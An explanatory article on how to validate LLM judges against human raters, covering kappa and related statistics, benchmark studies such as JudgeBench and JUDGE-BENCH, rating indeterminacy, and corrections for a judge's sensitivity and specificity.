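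Kappa adds some information because it equals phi when the judge and the human pass the same share of answers and is closer to zero when they don't. In the example with 40 shared passes and 30 shared fails, phi is 0.408 and kappa is 0.400, because the judge passed 60 percent of answers and the human passed 50 percent.

The size of the gap doesn't show whether the judge or the human was more lenient. Phi, kappa and F1, which combines precision and recall, all stay the same if the counts of the two kinds of error are swapped. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the human also passed, and recall is the same as sensitivity. The judge in the example has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80. Swapping the error counts would reverse those values, so Rao and Callison-Burch ask researchers who omit the confusion matrix to report at least precision and recall.

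Abstentions can change what the statistic measures. In another of their examples, the human and the judge each mark 100 items as met, unmet or impossible to assess:

| Treatment of abstentions | Items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop items on which either rater abstained | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count abstentions as unmet | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep abstention as a third label | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

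The first row covers only the items that both raters decided. The second counts "I can't tell" as a negative verdict, and the third measures whether the judge abstains on the same items as the human. Any of these could be appropriate, but evaluators should state which one they chose and how often each rater abstained.

A rubric with several criteria requires a similar choice, between computing one kappa from all the decisions and averaging the kappas for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine an easy criterion with a kappa of 0.9 and a hard, rarely met one with a kappa of 0.2. Pooling the decisions gives a kappa of about 0.85, which would hide the judge's weakness on the hard criterion, while averaging gives 0.55.

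### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges on three sets of answer pairs: MT-Bench; JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness; and RewardBench, where each pair has a chosen and a rejected answer. On MT-Bench, percent agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Norman and colleagues conclude that uncorrected agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell answers apart.

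Chance correction can't explain a gap that large. The judge with the highest kappa on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. With balanced labels, an agreement of 0.849 would give these kappas:

two labels: (0.849 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.70

three labels: (0.849 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.77

Correcting for chance would lower agreement from 0.849 to 0.511 only if chance agreement were 0.69. With two labels, both raters would have to favor the same label, each using it on about 81 percent of items, but Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced.

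More likely, the two figures cover different items, because the agreement figure excludes ties and kappa apparently includes them. With three balanced labels, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to about 67 percent agreement, close to the 66 percent that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. If kappa does include ties, about half of the 34-point gap comes from how ties are treated and half from chance correction.

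The other two benchmarks support this explanation. With two balanced labels, the gap between agreement and kappa equals the share of items on which the raters disagree. The table below compares that expected gap with the average gap for the 21 judges.

| Benchmark | Average agreement | Expected gap | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
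| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

Chance correction accounts for nearly all of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench, but less than half of it on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues attribute the larger gap on MT-Bench to its three balanced labels, but three balanced labels produce less chance agreement than two, which should make the gap smaller.

RewardBench also shows how kappa can fail completely. The usual loading script for this kind of test always puts the chosen answer first, so the correct label never changes and every judge has a kappa of exactly 0. After Norman and colleagues randomized the order, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

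Their comparison of judges across benchmarks uses kappa throughout, so the mismatch over ties does not affect it. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences could change their order. On JudgeBench, the range was 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, but 0.31 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. A judge that matches people's preferences may therefore still be poor at recognizing correct answers.

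Two judges were very consistent but strongly favored one answer position. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, meaning it gave almost the same verdicts on every run. Its position bias was 0.192, on a scale where 0 means both positions win equally often and 0.5 means one always wins. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Repeating the same prompt can't reveal position bias, so Norman and colleagues also recommend swapping the order of the answers. Bias towards longer answers was below 0.011 for every judge, though they tested only one prompt.

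### Scoring, ranking and filtering

If the judge's output will be used as a score, such as the percentage of correct answers, evaluators should compare the judge's pass rate with the human pass rate for each model. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a score, so a judge that disagrees with people on 30 percent of answers can still produce the right total. Pi is a useful summary because it falls when the pass rates differ. Correlation alone is not enough. Han and colleagues found that 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but nine of those 36 then failed the kappa test.

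For ranking, the most direct evidence comes from comparing the judge's order with the human order, on models about as close in quality as those the judge will have to rank. When there are too few models for this comparison, balanced accuracy can help evaluators choose between judges, provided the error rates are similar across models. Evaluators should check those rates separately for each model, since an average can hide a judge's bias towards one of them.

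When a judge filters answers, for example to decide which ones reach a customer or enter a training set, evaluators need its sensitivity, its specificity and the share of good answers they expect in practice. Suppose a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity filters 1,000 answers. If 500 are good, it passes 450 good answers and 50 bad ones, so one in ten of the passed answers is bad. If only 100 are good, it passes 90 good answers and 90 bad ones, so half are bad. A developer who had tested the judge on a balanced sample would expect the first result and could get the second.

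## Whether human-level agreement makes a judge valid

Evaluators often conclude that a judge can replace human raters because it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. This reasoning works best when the target is human preference. If a company wants to know which of two replies its customers would choose, the customers' choices define the right answer. Customers disagree with each other, so no judge could match them all. An evaluator who would accept one more human rater has little reason to reject a judge that agrees with the existing raters at least as often as that person would.

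Most objections accept this case but point out that people also use LLM judges for many other things.

### From one task to another

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested whether agreement carries over between tasks. They assembled JUDGE-BENCH, which contains 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already labelled. The tasks include translation, dialogue, summaries, toxicity and mathematical reasoning. Eleven models received the human raters' instructions, where available, and had to answer with only a label. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for graded scores.

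GPT-4o had an average kappa of 0.28, the same as the open model Llama-3.1-70B. The average hides a very wide range:

| Dataset | What the raters judged | GPT-4o's kappa | Human upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-natural | Following instructions | 0.84 | not available |
| QAGS | Factual consistency of summaries | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Inferential strategies | Type of reasoning used | 0.42 | 1.00 |
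| Topical Chat | Quality of dialogue | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 | Safety of conversations | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The upper bound is the average kappa between a single rater and the raters' combined label. A developer who had validated GPT-4o on QAGS would have found it almost at the human level, but could not have predicted its performance on Topical Chat from that result. Task difficulty doesn't explain the whole range, since the human raters agreed fairly well on Topical Chat.

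Models sometimes refused to label sensitive material or gave an explanation instead, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each invalid reply with a random label. Random labels pull kappa towards zero, so they make a judge look worse on items it declined to label. All six models in the main results had a kappa below zero on the safety dataset DICES-990, and random labels can't explain the lowest, GPT-4o's −0.24. The models may really disagree with the human raters about what is unsafe, but the same pattern would appear if the human and model labels were coded in opposite directions.

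On graded data, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Non-experts may rely more on surface features that models also pick up, although Bavaresco and colleagues call this explanation speculative. The models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is a drawback because judges mostly grade machine output.

These models are from 2024, and current judges would probably score higher on many of the datasets. But in the 2026 studies by Omar and colleagues and by Norman and colleagues, a judge's success still depended heavily on the dataset. The practical solution is to validate the judge on the task it will perform, which Bavaresco and colleagues also recommend. They found that changes to the prompt, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, did not reliably improve agreement.

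### Errors hidden in the average

Even on the right task, the errors behind two equal agreement rates can be very different. Suppose an evaluator collects labels for 100 answers to medical questions. Twenty are critical because a wrong label could let dangerous advice through, and the other 80 differ mainly in tone and detail.

| | Items | People agree with each other | Judge agrees with people |
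|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 20 | 20 (100%) | 14 (70%) |
| Other | 80 | 62 (77.5%) | 68 (85%) |
| Total | 100 | 82 (82%) | 82 (82%) |

The judge's agreement rate exactly matches the human baseline, even though it gets six of the 20 critical answers wrong and people get none wrong. Its higher agreement on the other items, where people disagree about matters of taste, offsets these errors.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), a small study, found something similar. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge that information was missing or ask for it. In a blinded sample of 50 replies, four LLM judges counted between 66 and 84 percent as doing so, while two independent clinicians counted 52 and 70 percent.

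The judges were most lenient where leniency matters most, on the 28 replies where important clinical information was missing. There they credited 29 percentage points more than the majority of the human raters did, compared with only three points more on administrative and rewriting tasks. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the sample is small and Afrasyab both sorted the items and was one of the three human raters.

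Reporting agreement separately for critical items solves part of the problem, but the estimate is imprecise when there are few of them. With 14 matches out of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 percent. Even 20 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 84 percent. If critical cases are rare, evaluators should collect extra ones and then weight the results when calculating overall agreement.

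### When the raters are wrong

Agreement with people is a poor target if people choose the wrong answer. Suppose raters pick the wrong answer in 20 of 100 pairs. A judge that is always right will agree with them on 80 pairs, while one that makes exactly the same mistakes will agree on all 100. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that under their own method, people and LLMs may appear aligned only because they have similar biases.

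*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that human raters are likely to misjudge answers to hard questions. Crowd workers have little time and may lack the knowledge to check a proof or a program, so they may favour the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. The paper proposes that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then consider style. For instance, if a model is asked for the capital of Spain, it should get more credit for "Barcelona" than for "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question.

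Their benchmark, JudgeBench, is unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH despite the name. It uses labels based on correctness instead of preference, and Tan and colleagues built it as follows:

1. They took difficult questions with known answers or automatic tests, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times.
3. A program checked the answers. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checked them as well, and the researchers removed cases where the two checks disagreed, since these were usually formatting problems.
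4. They kept questions that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a right answer with a wrong one.

This produced 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders and got no credit for a pair if its two verdicts conflicted.

With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 51 percent of pairs. Tan and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, which is a little harsh, because a judge that guessed at random separately for each order would be right both times in only 25 percent of pairs. With a better prompt, GPT-4o reached 57 percent, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, reached 81 percent. Newer judges do better still; Norman and colleagues report kappas of up to 0.88.

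The benchmark also helps explain why judges fail, because a judge that can't solve a problem often can't recognise the right solution. GPT-4o solved about 55 percent of the questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65 percent and judged 64 percent of the pairs correctly. Coding was an exception, since Claude solved 88 percent of the problems but judged only 64 percent of the pairs correctly.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against treating agreement among several LLM judges as a sign of quality when there is no answer key. GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then scored how comprehensive each step of the reasoning was compared with the court's own. The students rated 22 different cases.

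The judges agreed with each other more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. But each judge correlated only weakly with the students' average score, at 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human scores were a noisy standard. Most were 4 or 5 out of 5, and the students were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time, so small differences had a large effect on alpha. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's scores, the reliability of a three-student average is roughly:

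(3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Even a perfect judge would then be expected to correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about 70 percent of that limit. The judges and the students also ranked the study's three prompts in the same order. The study shows that agreement between judges is no replacement for human labels, but it can't show how far the judges were from a correct assessment.

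### Items with more than one defensible label

Rating instructions sometimes allow several answers, so a judge and a rater can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a comment may be toxic if it is sincere but harmless if it is a joke between friends. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater may consider both labels reasonable.

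Most validation studies use forced choice, in which each rater has to pick one label. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking instead for a response set, which contains every label the rater considers reasonable. The example below shows what forced choice can hide, assuming that raters who accept both labels pick one at random.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both reasonable | "Toxic" under forced choice | Accept "toxic" |
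|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% | 70% |
| Comment B | 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% | 55% |

Forced choice gives the same result for both comments, but a website that removes anything at least 60 percent of raters could reasonably call toxic should remove A and keep B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, one can't recover the response sets from forced-choice data unless the instructions specify what to do when several labels apply.

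Requiring raters to pick one label can understate a judge's agreement with people, because the judge may resolve doubtful cases differently. If a person and a judge both consider "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable, but the person usually picks the first and the judge the second, their labels will usually differ even though they have the same view.

To measure how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues had commercial LLMs label the same items with both forced-choice ratings and response sets, ten times each. They then selected a judge using various agreement statistics and checked how well it matched people on two practical tasks, filtering content and estimating how common a property is. In the conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31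 percent worse than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, the judge that ranked first for toxicity with response sets ranked seventh with forced choice.

The main weakness is that the human response sets were simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In comment A, this share is one third (15 of the 45 percent who chose "not toxic"). The researchers tried a range of shares based on the LLMs' own behaviour. At low shares, the best forced-choice statistic did almost as well as response sets, with a substantial difference only at shares of about 0.2 to 0.3. The figure of 31 percent is therefore an upper estimate that depends on people behaving somewhat like the models.

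The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and explain when to use it. If that isn't possible, evaluators can ask raters for response sets, meaning every label they find acceptable, and compare the share of people who accept each label with the share of judge runs that do. Where forced-choice labels already exist, collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for about 100 items worked almost as well in the experiments. These remedies still measure agreement with people, but they let raters express uncertainty.

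### Correcting for the judge's errors

Another approach is to measure the judge's errors and adjust for them, instead of asking whether the judge is good enough to replace people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this for judges that pass or fail answers. It uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

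Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are truly good. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, so it is right 85 percent of the time:

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.85

That would beat a human baseline of 82 percent. But the judge also passes 30 percent of the bad answers, so the pass rate it reports is:

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.69

The model looks nine points better than it is. Grading more answers won't help, because the estimate will only settle more firmly on 69 percent. The correction works backwards from the reported rate:

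true pass rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.65 = 0.60

This judge overstates a model's pass rate if the true rate is below about 86 percent and understates it if the true rate is higher.

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers with both human and judge labels. This adds uncertainty, which Lee and colleagues include in the confidence interval. With 1,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad ones, the corrected estimate in the example has a margin of error of about eight points. The uncorrected estimate has a margin of about three points, but it is centred on the wrong value.

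Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human labels for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average error in the models' win rates close to zero. The 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 95 to 99 percent of the time, but they were wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

An evaluator with 200 human labels could also skip the judge and estimate the pass rate directly from 200 random answers. In the example, the margin of error would be about 6.8 points, compared with eight points for the corrected estimate. Even an unlimited number of judged answers would only reduce the corrected estimate's margin to the same 6.8 points. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction beats human labels alone only when both are above about 85 percent and the true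 pass rate is near one half. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The correction is more attractive when evaluators can reuse an existing calibration set. The correction remains valid if the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

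### When the correction fails

The condition of stable error rates often fails when evaluators compare models. Suppose a second model also gives 60 percent good answers, but its bad answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The judge reports a pass rate of 77 percent for this model. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the first model gives:

(0.77 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 ≈ 0.72

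The two models are equally good, but the raw results put them 8 points apart and the corrected results put them 12 points apart, so the correction has made the comparison worse. The correction divides by Youden's J, which enlarges any mismatch in the error rates, especially when the judge is weak.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. In mathematics, Gemma 4 31B was a fairly stable judge, with a J of 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's. In biology, its J was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen. The other judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's biology answers, which is close to guessing. One biology comparison that used shared error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

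Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, with confidence intervals, before trusting a corrected comparison. If J differs clearly between models, they need separate calibration sets. If J is low, it is usually better to distrust all the estimates. Similar values of J are not enough to justify trusting the comparison, because sensitivity and specificity can differ between models in opposite directions and leave their sum unchanged.

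Another method, PPI++, starts from the average human label in a sample of the model's own answers. It adjusts this average according to how much the judge's pass rate on the remaining answers differs from its pass rate on the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was more stable with weak judges. But it needs a representative sample of answers from each model. Lee and colleagues show that this type of estimate becomes biased if the share of good answers differs between the labelled sample and the rest.

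If the judge's errors depend on something measurable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the judge's rate separately for short and long answers, then averaging the results. That makes the overall rate more accurate, but it doesn't identify which answers the judge got wrong. A judge that misses six of 20 dangerous answers would still miss them after the correction, so the method is of little use for filtering.

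All of these corrections also treat the human label as the truth. If raters tend to pass long answers that contain mistakes, the corrected pass rate will match the inflated one those raters would have given. For questions with checkable answers, evaluators can avoid this by calibrating the judge against verified answers, as Fiedler did with the exam questions.
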